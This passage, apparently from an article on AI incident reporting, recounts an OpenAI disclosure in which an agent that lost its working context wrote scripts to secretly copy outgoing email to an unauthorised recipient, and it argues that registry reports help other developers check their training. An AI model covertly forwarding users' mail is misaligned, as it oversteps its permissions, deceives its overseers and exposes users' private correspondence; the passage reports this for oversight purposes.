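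The same article describes an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent lost its working context and then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so no notice would have been due. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Other developers may train their models in similar ways, and a report in the registry could prompt them to check.
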